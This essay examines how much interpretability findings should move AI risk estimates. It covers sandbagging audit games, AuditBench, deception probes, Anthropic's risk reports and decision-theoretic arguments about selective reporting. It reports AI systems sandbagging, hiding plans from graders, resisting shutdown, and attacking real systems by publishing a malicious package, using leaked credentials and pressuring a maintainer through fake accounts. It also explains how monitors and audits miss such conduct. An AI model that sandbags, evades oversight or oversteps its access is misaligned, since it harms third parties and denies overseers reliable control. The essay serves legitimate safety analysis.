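*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added harmless models. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to confuse the blue team investigating them. The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes.

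The blue team classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. In a second phase, with another 80 person-hours and the ability to train the models, it classified two of five correctly, still slightly worse than guessing. The probes pointed correctly to one sandbagger across many tests, but the double negatives set off false alarms, and the team had trouble deciding which results to trust. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate a hit rate from a single blue team and only ten models across the trial and final games.

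In the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance every time. Some harmless models also improved, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. But a developer that wants to measure its model's capabilities may not need to prove that the model isn't sandbagging if it can first train the sandbagging away. The paper warns that this may be infeasible for messy, open-ended tasks, where it is hard to demonstrate a perfect answer.

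For the larger AuditBench study, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to impossible coding problems. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the behaviour.

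The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which had a second AI write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, although on one model that opposed AI regulation they raised successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. In another case the autoencoder found features about the format of programming contests, which pointed towards the faked coding solutions, but the investigator failed to work out what they meant and went on asking general questions about puzzles.

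On AuditBench's hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. If an auditor found the flaw that rarely and otherwise reported that the model was fine, the likelihood ratio of a clean report would be 0.78 at best. AuditBench can't show whether it would be that good, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour and the investigator always has to guess.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

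Researchers measure hit rates on model organisms because they know which flaws those models have. But developers mainly worry about flaws that nobody planted, and there are several reasons to doubt that the same hit rates apply to those flaws.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They installed each quirk in up to seven ways and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. They tried to find the quirks with several tools, including "activation oracles", which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The oracles led an investigator to the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's output. The rate was 10.8% when the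 researchers mixed the quirk into one stage of a model's ordinary training instead of adding it afterwards. Natural flaws presumably also come from ordinary training, so hit rates on standard model organisms could be several times higher than the rates for natural flaws.

Hit rates measured on planted flaws could also be too low. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a flaw often damages a model's general abilities, which can make the flaw harder to find. The "logit lens", a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words, did better on altered models that had stayed closer to the original. A developer therefore can't correct its hit rate by subtracting a fixed amount.

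How well a probe detects lies can also depend on the kind of lie it was trained on. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B was instructed to tell with spontaneous lies, which it told because the situation gave it a reason to. Probes trained on instructed lies were 89% accurate on spontaneous ones, compared with 93% for probes trained on spontaneous lies. The gap was much larger when the probes also had to distinguish fabrications from omissions. Probes trained on instructed lies then correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, but over 99% of honest replies. Probes trained on spontaneous lies transferred well to instructed ones, so developers could improve their probes by collecting more spontaneous lies.

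Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, think a more basic problem is that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. They discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. The model might have been planning to fool the system that monitored it, or just have picked up a habit of writing harsher summaries for some people. A detector of strategic deception should flag the first and perhaps not the second, but researchers can't tell from the output alone which it was. Smith and colleagues consider model organisms useful but say they raise the same questions about belief and motive.

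A naturally deceptive model might also be easier to catch than one deliberately trained to deceive. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform automatically, but a model that decided for itself when to sandbag would have to reason about it. That reasoning could expose the model or help it adapt to the investigation.

### When alarms are wrong

The case for treating alarming findings as more reliable assumes that someone has properly confirmed them, and interpretability researchers can make mistakes in confirming them too. For example, the forty replies that the probe flagged a week before a release could all be false alarms. If the developer ran the probe on 4,000 conversations and its false alarm rate is 1%, we would expect forty flags even from a completely honest model. Forty flags are alarming only if that is well above what the probe gives on honest replies, or if people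 read the flagged replies and find lies.

Feature labels can make a model seem safer or more dangerous than it is. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested whether features labelled as deception were related to a model's strategic lies. It reports that these features failed to prevent clear cases of lying, and suggests that either the automatic labels are inadequate or the lying depends on computations spread more widely through the model. If a label is that unreliable, a developer shouldn't be reassured when a "deception" feature is inactive, and a critic shouldn't treat an active one as proof that the model is lying.

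Steering can produce false confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator a tool that steered models towards honesty, and the models often confessed to misalignment that they did not have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

Many of these mistakes come from missing controls. Luikham steered a model away from deception and turned 97% of a small set of fabricated answers into honest ones. Steering in random directions did the same for 35%. Without that comparison, a researcher who had picked a meaningless direction could have reported that it controlled about a third of the fabricated answers. Szablewski and colleagues checked for illusory results by scoring each model for quirks it did not have. Many of their logit lens results were no better than this background level.

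Probes need similar checks. A large model's activations contain thousands of numbers per token, so a linear probe can usually separate a few hundred replies perfectly even when the labels are random. Researchers can repeatedly shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and count how often it does as well on new data as it did with the real labels. If it often does, the original result is probably due to chance. Passing this test still does not show that the probe detects deception. Bajwa and Poesio cite earlier work in which probes for truth failed on simple negations, which suggests that they had learned something that only correlated with truth in the training data.

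### Nanda's argument for a layer of defence

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability is unlikely to become a highly reliable way to find deception in very advanced AI. He had previously believed it could. The usual argument for interpretability is that a deceptive model can easily fake what it says, but faking its own computations would be much harder. Nanda thinks its proponents rightly criticise tests of behaviour but do not apply the same scrutiny to interpretability.

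His reasons are partly that current tools leave errors and miss features, and that models seem to contain a long tail of messy, half-learned rules alongside the parts researchers can explain. Nobody knows whether ruling out deception would require understanding 90% of a model or 99.99%. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, and thinks that failing to find it is little evidence that it is absent. He is also unsure how far research might get, especially once AI systems do much of it.

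The likelihood ratios support Nanda on broad claims of safety, where the ratio is 0.55 at half coverage and the true coverage could be lower. He seems too pessimistic about narrow claims. If researchers suspect a specific mechanism and have shown that their tool detects it in realistic models, then finding nothing can be good evidence that the mechanism is absent.

Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability, as one imperfect layer among several. Probes take little enough compute to run all the time, and they can pass suspicious cases to slower checks that take more resources. How much they add depends on whether they miss the same things as the other layers. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's output misses 20% of deceptive actions and a probe misses 50%. Together they miss only 10% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if the probe misses everything the monitor misses.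 A probe adds a great deal for the identical denials that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested, because a monitor that read only the text could not have told the lie from the truth.

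## How have AI developers used their own interpretability findings?

Between October 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic published system cards, risk reports and incident reports assessing the safety of its own models. Most of these documents include interpretability findings, some of which made a model look safer and others less safe. Anthropic has usually treated both kinds of finding as supporting evidence, alongside behavioral tests.

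### From the pilot report to Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's first reassuring rating appears to have relied little on interpretability. In the October 2025 pilot report, Bowman and colleagues rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 as very low but not completely negligible. They based this on the model's capabilities, its behavior and the safeguards limiting it, and their summary does not mention interpretability. They were moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They did not think these points were enough, so they also examined the most likely routes to sabotage one by one. METR and an internal Anthropic review team both endorsed the rating but doubted parts of the argument and evidence.

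Bowman and colleagues called their document a "risk report" because it described the risk they saw. A safety case, as they used the term, would have argued that the risk was below a level set in advance. Because there was no such level, it is harder to say what standard a reassuring finding had to meet.

By the time the pilot report came out, Anthropic had a problem with behavioural tests because Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was far better than earlier models at recognising them. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* explains that this made it hard to tell whether the model was well aligned or only behaved well when it guessed it was being watched. For the model's system card, Anthropic's researchers found internal representations linked to recognising artificial scenarios and suppressed them. In some tests the model then behaved worse, though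 by Anthropic's account no worse than earlier models.

The finding shows that some of the model's good behaviour depended on those representations, but not why. Anthropic concluded that there was nothing malicious about this, and Transformer compares the reasoning to the idea that people behave better when they think someone cares. That may be right, but a model that was hiding bad intentions from its testers would also behave worse once it stopped noticing tests. The size of the decline is more useful for a risk estimate, because it gives some idea of how much ordinary tests overstate the model's good behaviour. Outsiders could read replies in which the model wrote that it suspected a test, but they could not suppress its features and repeat the experiment.

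In its February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used interpretability more clearly as evidence in the model's favor. It listed exploratory interpretability investigations after five other kinds of evidence that the model could not have undermined its own alignment assessment, including the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. The claim depended little on interpretability, because a model that often fails at long, complicated tasks probably can't consistently deceive a whole team of testers.

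METR could check that part of the argument itself. The evidence for its March 2026 review included its own measurement of how long a software task Opus 4.6 could complete, preliminary results from unreleased tests, and material that Anthropic shared privately. In response to the review, Anthropic sent METR a revised version of the text in March, and METR expected the public report to be updated to resemble it. In May, METR found that another part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, on the automation of AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion.

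### Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5

The most striking findings that pointed to risk came in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The model's features for concealment and manipulation were active while it searched for passwords and posted confidential code. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* also describes a training episode in which the model reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from the system grading it, but wrote nothing about this in its scratchpad, the space where it works through a problem.

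The training episode is one of the better arguments for looking inside models, because someone who read only the scratchpad would have missed the plan to avoid detection. The feature labels are weaker evidence, but the model's misconduct was clear without them.

Anthropic also had reassuring evidence. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of the model, and Anthropic described the final version as "greatly improved", although it did not think reckless and deceptive behaviour had disappeared. In its update on alignment risk, Anthropic kept its overall rating at "very low", but wrote that the risk was "higher than for previous models" and that it would need to speed up its work on reducing risk. The model's actions alone could explain the increase, and nobody outside the company can tell how much the evidence from the features contributed to it.

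In the next major system card, for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the model's alignment to be roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than that of Mythos Preview. The card reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability evidence again counted against the model, indicating that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Clearer instructions may be enough to fix a model that breaks rules because it doesn't understand them, but they will probably do less for one that represents an action as wrong and takes it anyway.

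### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second full Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", though Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The report focuses on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2.

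Anthropic builds its argument on misalignment from eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Others concern problems that Anthropic knows about, problems that appear only in certain situations, and safeguards such as monitoring. Claim 3 deals with the most worrying possibility, which is that a model has severe misalignment across most situations and nobody has found it. Anthropic considers this "very unlikely" and gives four supporting claims:

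| Claim | What it relies on | How likely severe hidden misalignment is on this evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| 3.2 | Experience with training designed to make models misaligned | Somewhat unlikely |
| 3.3 | The training that these particular models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| 3.4 | The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

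Claim 3.4 draws on interpretability evidence because Anthropic's alignment assessments combine behavioural tests with analyses of the model's internals. Here that evidence counts in the model's favour, although the Mythos 5 assessment also contained the finding about the model's awareness that it was breaking rules. These two uses are compatible because a model can knowingly break a rule to finish a task without having a hidden aim that it pursues everywhere.

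Some invented numbers illustrate how much interpretability could contribute. Suppose claims 3.1 to 3.3 leave a 10% chance that a model has severe hidden misalignment. Suppose also that a misaligned model would pass the behavioural tests 60% of the time, and a safe model would always pass. A pass then lowers the chance of misalignment to about 6%. If interpretability catches half of the misaligned models that pass the behavioural tests, a pass on both lowers the chance to about 3%. If it catches none of them, the chance stays at about 6%.

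The four claims also overlap. Anthropic's experience with earlier models is reassuring only if those models were free of severe hidden misalignment, and the company judged them with earlier versions of the same kinds of assessment. A blind spot in these assessments that has lasted for several model generations would weaken both claims 3.1 and 3.4. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make any assessment based on their behaviour too optimistic.

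Anthropic also relies on its models' written reasoning, which has its own weakness. In a commentary on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, points to Anthropic's disclosure that it had exposed this reasoning to grading pressure during training. A model graded on its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable. Such training puts less direct pressure on activations, which makes evidence from them more valuable, whatever its faults.

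METR published an outside review of the misalignment chapter on 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

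METR agreed with the rating without relying much on the part of the argument that interpretability supports. If a model can't do serious damage undetected, the risk is low whether or not anyone has correctly interpreted its features. This reason weakens as models become more capable, and capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer register improvements. If that continues, a "low" rating will depend more on evidence that the models are well aligned, and METR found that evidence inadequate.

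### How Anthropic's explanation of the 2026 break-ins changed

On 30 July 2026, two weeks before the Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment left them connected. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was a simulation.

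Anthropic gave Congress a similar explanation. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy campaigner whose criticisms Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the company wrote in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked this back. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has accepted that the company could have handled this better.

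The July explanation was exculpatory and was based on what the models had written about their own beliefs. Anthropic soon retreated from it. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic still blamed poor operational security but added two alignment problems (motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task). In a much longer assessment published on 9 September, it disclosed a fourth incident and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

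In the worst incident, Mythos 5 was given the task of retrieving secret information from a fictional company's computer. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, for the target to install. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, probably all belonging to security firms that scan new software. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the firm's live database.

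Most of the evidence against the July explanation came from behavioural experiments. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described what it was seeing as real after only 1% of its actions. It could recognise the real internet but rarely did so during the incident.

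Anthropic then tested whether the stated belief had caused the attack. It replayed the transcript from just before the model committed to uploading the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model still acted outside its test environment about 45% of the time, with or without the added signs. Blocking the supposed cause is the EPA's preferred test of a mechanism, and here it did not remove the effect.

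Another replay partly supports July's original explanation, though that explanation was too generous to the model. When Anthropic inserted a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. The model's behavior therefore depended at least partly on whether its targets seemed real.

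Anthropic used interpretability to look for beliefs that the model had not written down. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, produces a paragraph describing an activation. Another, the T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word. The results for Mythos 5 were weakly inculpatory:

- In sentences that described the environment as simulated, the T-lens picked up words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text.
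- Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that it was real, though nothing in the nearby text said so.
- In follow-up questioning, the model gave 2,430 answers in which it described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated. The autoencoder repeatedly described 103 of them (4%) as rationalisation.

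Anthropic called these results inconclusive on their own, which seems right. The autoencoder can invent things, and a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only restate what the model was openly writing. A reader interpreting the 19% would also want to know how often the tool describes an environment as real when the model is in a simulation.

The findings were mixed for a second model, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. At one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real, the autoencoder indicated that the model kept constructing reasons to continue. Anthropic found no sign elsewhere in the model's reasoning that it was deliberately hiding doubts or secretly believed its environment was real. That null result counts in the model's favor, but how much depends on how often the tools detect such signs when they are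 present.

Anthropic also compared this model's answers to follow-up questions. The autoencoder gave stable signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but then carried on with its task. It gave no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. The comparison is a good idea, but it may have been too small to show much. The figures leave only 15 answers in which the model did as it said. If those were the comparison group, there was a 48% chance of finding no rationalisation even if it was equally common in them.

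Anthropic wrote that it trusted the models' written reasoning and answers to questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is a little surprising, since trust in written reasoning had caused July's mistake. Automated oversight could fail in the same way. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

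Outsiders can check much of this. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can compare the model's input with its output, and METR has agreed to investigate the incidents with wide access. But readers cannot reproduce the autoencoder and T-lens results from the transcript, because that requires the model's activations.

The September assessment also bears on claim 3.4 of the Risk Report. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. This doesn't refute the claim, which concerns hidden aims across most situations. In these incidents the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, and Anthropic found no sign that they had other goals, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. But the audits missed one serious problem, so the fact that they found no hidden aims, which would be harder to detect,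 is less reassuring than it was in August.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In a further incident in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so misconfiguration could not explain the model's actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 test runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

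Anthropic and the institute published separate investigations on 23 October. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The institute found that the model continued even when told its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When asked, it often acknowledged that continuing would cause harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

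This account was incriminating from the start, and its main figures are about behaviour. Anyone who can run the model can replay a transcript, so the developer and a government institute could each investigate the same conduct.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers have also used interpretability research to explain bad behaviour. In 2025, OpenAI researchers studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after training on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature for a "toxic persona" that controlled much of the change. Strengthening it made an ordinary model behave maliciously, and suppressing it made an altered model behave better. The finding was alarming because it showed how easily training can go wrong, though it was reassuring to have a way to notice and reverse the damage. Because OpenAI had altered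 these models on purpose, the work provided little evidence about the risk from any model the company was selling.

The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a finding that more clearly counted against a suspected risk, though it did not use activations. Outside researchers had reported that some models sabotaged a script meant to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. The team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and tried different instructions. When the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the model stopped resisting. The team concluded that ambiguous instructions had caused the behavior. Anyone who can send prompts to the model can repeat the experiment.

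A result like this may not carry over to longer tasks, where a clear instruction can have much less effect after many hours. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 immediately before its next action which systems were in scope, the model stopped in 90% of replays. It stopped in only 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the action.

METR, an outside organization, assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Developers can also base release decisions on a model's capabilities, without any finding about its internals. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities.

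### Has interpretability decided a risk rating?

Anthropic's published ratings provide the best test, because the company has given several in a row and described much of the evidence for them:

| Evidence from inside the model | Direction | Anthropic's rating | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None mentioned in the summary (Opus 4) | – | Very low | Capabilities and behaviour |
| Exploratory investigations (Opus 4.6) | Exculpatory | Very low | Capabilities and behaviour |
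| Concealment and manipulation features (Mythos Preview) | Inculpatory | Very low, but higher than before | Little, as access was restricted |
| Alignment assessment, including awareness of transgression (Mythos 5) | Mixed | Low | METR read the internal report |

None of these ratings clearly depended on interpretability. Anthropic rated Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 the same, although it cited interpretability only for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's misconduct was enough to justify more concern, and its features pointed in the same direction. The rating went up in August despite any reassurance interpretability contributed to claim 3.4, and METR accepted "low" mainly for a reason other than interpretability.

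Interpretability may still have influenced the people who chose the ratings. If Anthropic had found clear signs of a hidden goal in Opus 4.6, it presumably would not have called the risk very low, so the absence of such signs had some effect. To measure that effect, Anthropic would have to state what rating it would have given without the interpretability evidence.

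## Should findings that lower a risk estimate meet a higher standard?

A wrong reassurance could do serious harm, which is a good reason to require more certainty before relaxing a precaution. The sponsor also has an interest in a reassuring result, so a report of one should change people's minds less. Much of the disagreement about a higher standard comes from confusing how certain to be before acting with how much weight to give the evidence.

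### The cost of being wrong

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. In his view, how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

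"Inductive risk", a term from Carl Hempel, is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) applied the idea to animal tests of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. False positives, where a test shows harm that isn't there, lead to overly strict regulation and needless costs for industry, while false negatives, where it misses real harm, lead to lax regulation and damage people's health. With a given test, scientists can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, and the right balance depends partly on how much they value each outcome.

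Rudner and Douglas were not writing about AI, but their argument carries over to interpretability without much change, and a short derivation makes the stakes explicit. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous. Let D be the cost of needless caution, such as delaying a safe model, and L the loss from a wrong reassurance, such as releasing a dangerous one. Keeping a precaution costs D if the model is safe, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × D. Relaxing it costs L if the model is dangerous, so the expected cost is p × L. Relaxing the precaution is better when

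p × L < (1 − p) × D

which rearranges to

p < D / (D + L)

| Loss from a wrong reassurance (L) | Relax the precaution only if the probability of danger is below |
|---|---|
| Equal to D | 50% |
| 10 times D | 9.1% |
| 30 times D | 3.2% |
| 100 times D | 1.0% |
| 1,000 times D | 0.1% |

This rule is already very asymmetric. If L is 30 times D, an assessor has to be about 97% sure that a model is safe before relaxing a precaution, but a 4% chance of danger is enough to keep it. Even a weak alarm can be enough to restore the precaution. If the assessor thinks a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, the alarm only has to be 1.7 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one.

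Safety engineers follow a similar principle. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) note that moving from everyday reliability to the reliability of aviation takes a massive increase in rigour and evidence. They expect much more detailed justification for the most critical decisions about AI.

### Can a sponsor appeal to the stakes too?

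If scientists may weigh the consequences of error, so may a company's scientists, who might care more than other people about avoiding needless regulation. Wilholt (2009), in *Bias and values in scientific research*, asks how anyone can then call sponsored research biased rather than just say it reflects different values.

Ohnesorge (2020), in *The Limits of Conventional Justification*, explains two of Wilholt's cases. In the first, industry-funded studies of BPA used a possibly insensitive strain of rat. The scientists could argue that BPA has many valuable uses and that they preferred a test with few false alarms. In the second, a study funded by the Chemical Manufacturers' Association, the epidemiologist Richard Doll left brain cancers out of his count of deaths caused by vinyl chloride, a raw material for plastics. His reason was that only one study had linked them to the chemical, and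 nobody had tested the link independently. This set a higher bar for the alarming finding, even though asking for independent confirmation sounds rigorous.

Wilholt argues that researchers need shared conventions to trust one another's results, even if a different balance of errors would have been equally reasonable. He considers research biased when someone breaks such a convention to make a preferred result more likely. On this definition, industry funding alone doesn't make a study biased, and a university scientist with a favourite theory can be biased too.

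The definition is less useful for interpretability, which has so few conventions that a developer could report one probe out of several without breaking any. Ohnesorge raises a related problem with drug trials, where the conventions themselves can favour industry. By one estimate, companies leave 95% of the results of first-phase trials unpublished, as the accepted rules allow. If they published everything, researchers would detect harms better and benefits no worse. People can accept this criticism even if they weigh the two kinds of error differently, because more complete evidence helps with both.

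Sikorski (2024), in *Values, Bias and Replicability*, argues that if moral and political values may influence whether scientists accept a hypothesis, we would also have to accept some funder bias as legitimate. He would therefore keep such values out of the justification of hypotheses altogether. Douglas partly answers this. She lets scientists use values to decide which errors to risk, but not as evidence, and she would not excuse a scientist who sees a result because they want to see it. But it is often hard for outsiders to tell which way a scientist has used values.

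### How selective reporting changes a clean result

A numerical example makes the effect of incentives easier to see. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test misses 20% of the dangerous models and falsely flags 5% of the safe ones. The test gives clean results for 20 dangerous models and 855 safe ones, so a model with one clean result has a 20 / 875, or about 2.3%, chance of being dangerous. If L is 30 times D, this is below the threshold of 3.2%, and an assessor should relax the precaution.

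Suppose the sponsor now runs five independent tests of the same quality and reports only a clean result. The probability that all five flag a dangerous model is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the sponsor will have a clean result to report for about 67 of the 100 dangerous models and almost all of the 900 safe ones. The probability that a model with a reported clean result is dangerous is therefore 67 / 967, or about 7%, and the assessor should keep the precaution. Selective reporting alone reversed the decision, since the tests are as accurate as before and the published result is true.

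This can happen even if the sponsor hides only a few tests. If it runs two and reports only a clean one, the probability is already 3.9%. If it runs dozens, almost every dangerous model will pass at least one, so the assessor learns almost nothing from the report and the probability stays near 10%.

An assessor usually doesn't know whether the sponsor ran other tests. In this example, a 19% chance that the sponsor ran five tests and picked a clean one to report is enough to raise the probability of danger above the threshold. An assessor can therefore think the sponsor is probably honest and still be right to keep the precaution.

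Full reporting removes the need for this discount. If the sponsor reports all five results, the assessor can use them all:

| Clean results out of five | Probability that the model is dangerous | Decision if L is 30 times D |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.005% | Relax |
| 4 | 0.35% | Relax |
| 3 | 21% | Keep |
| 2 | 95% | Keep |
| 1 | 99.9% | Keep |

A sponsor that reports selectively could describe any of these rows as "one clean result". Once the assessor has all five results, the sponsor's wish for a clean one no longer affects what they mean. Full reporting also helps a developer whose model is safe, because about 98% of safe models would get at least four clean results, compared with 0.7% of dangerous ones.

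Real interpretability tests are not independent. If all five tests missed exactly the same models and raised the same false alarms, picking one to report would do no harm, but five clean results would be no stronger evidence than one. Reporting every result also wouldn't correct for a sponsor that chose all five tests because it expected the model to pass them.

### What economic models predict

Economists have studied what happens when readers know that a researcher wants a particular result. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) models drug trials in which a researcher tries to persuade an evaluator to accept a treatment. The researcher can choose favourable patients, put patients with better prospects in the treatment group, or report only the better of several results. The evaluator expects this and corrects for it.

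When accepting the treatment has a large downside for the evaluator, the evaluator is worse off if the researcher selects patients or results. But the evaluator can gain when the researcher manipulates which patients get the treatment, because the researcher uses private information that can make the comparison less noisy. In some cases, the evaluator becomes so sceptical that the researcher can't get credit for good results, and both would be better off with strict procedures that prevented manipulation.

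*Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* similarly finds that, in its model, a biased sponsor is always worse off if the reader can't see how much research it did. The sponsor has to do extra research to prove its honesty, and it often ends up disclosing everything it found. Applied to interpretability, this suggests that a developer with good results should want outsiders to see how many tests it ran.

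These predictions depend on readers being sceptical enough. *Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection* tested a version of the model in a laboratory. The people playing researchers behaved roughly as predicted, but the evaluators did not. The researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample, although in theory they should sometimes have lost. If regulators and journalists behave like these evaluators, a developer may benefit from selective reporting for longer than the theory implies.

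### The case for one standard of evidence

The main objection to a higher standard for findings that lower a risk estimate is that it can count the stakes twice. In the example, the honest estimate after a clean result is a 2.3% chance of danger, and the 3.2% threshold already reflects the judgment that a wrong reassurance is 30 times as bad as needless caution. An assessor might still triple the odds of danger "to be safe", which raises the probability to 6.6%, and compare that with the same threshold. This is equivalent to keeping the honest estimate and treating a wrong reassurance as 90 times as bad. That weighting may be right, but the assessor should then state it openly and defend it.

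I think this objection succeeds against extra caution about stakes, but not against a discount for selective reporting. When the assessor raises the probability from 2.3% to 7% because the sponsor may have hidden four tests, the adjustment would be the same even if a mistake would do almost no harm. The probability should also reflect how hard it is to show that something is absent, since that determines how often a dangerous model passes.

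Adding caution to the probability also misleads people who face different decisions. Barrett and colleagues consider a fictional robotics company that wants to use a developer's AI to write code for robots that work alongside people. They note that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which they could build into their own safety cases. A robot maker and a company that summarises meeting notes face very different potential losses, so each needs an estimate that hasn't been adjusted for someone else's caution.

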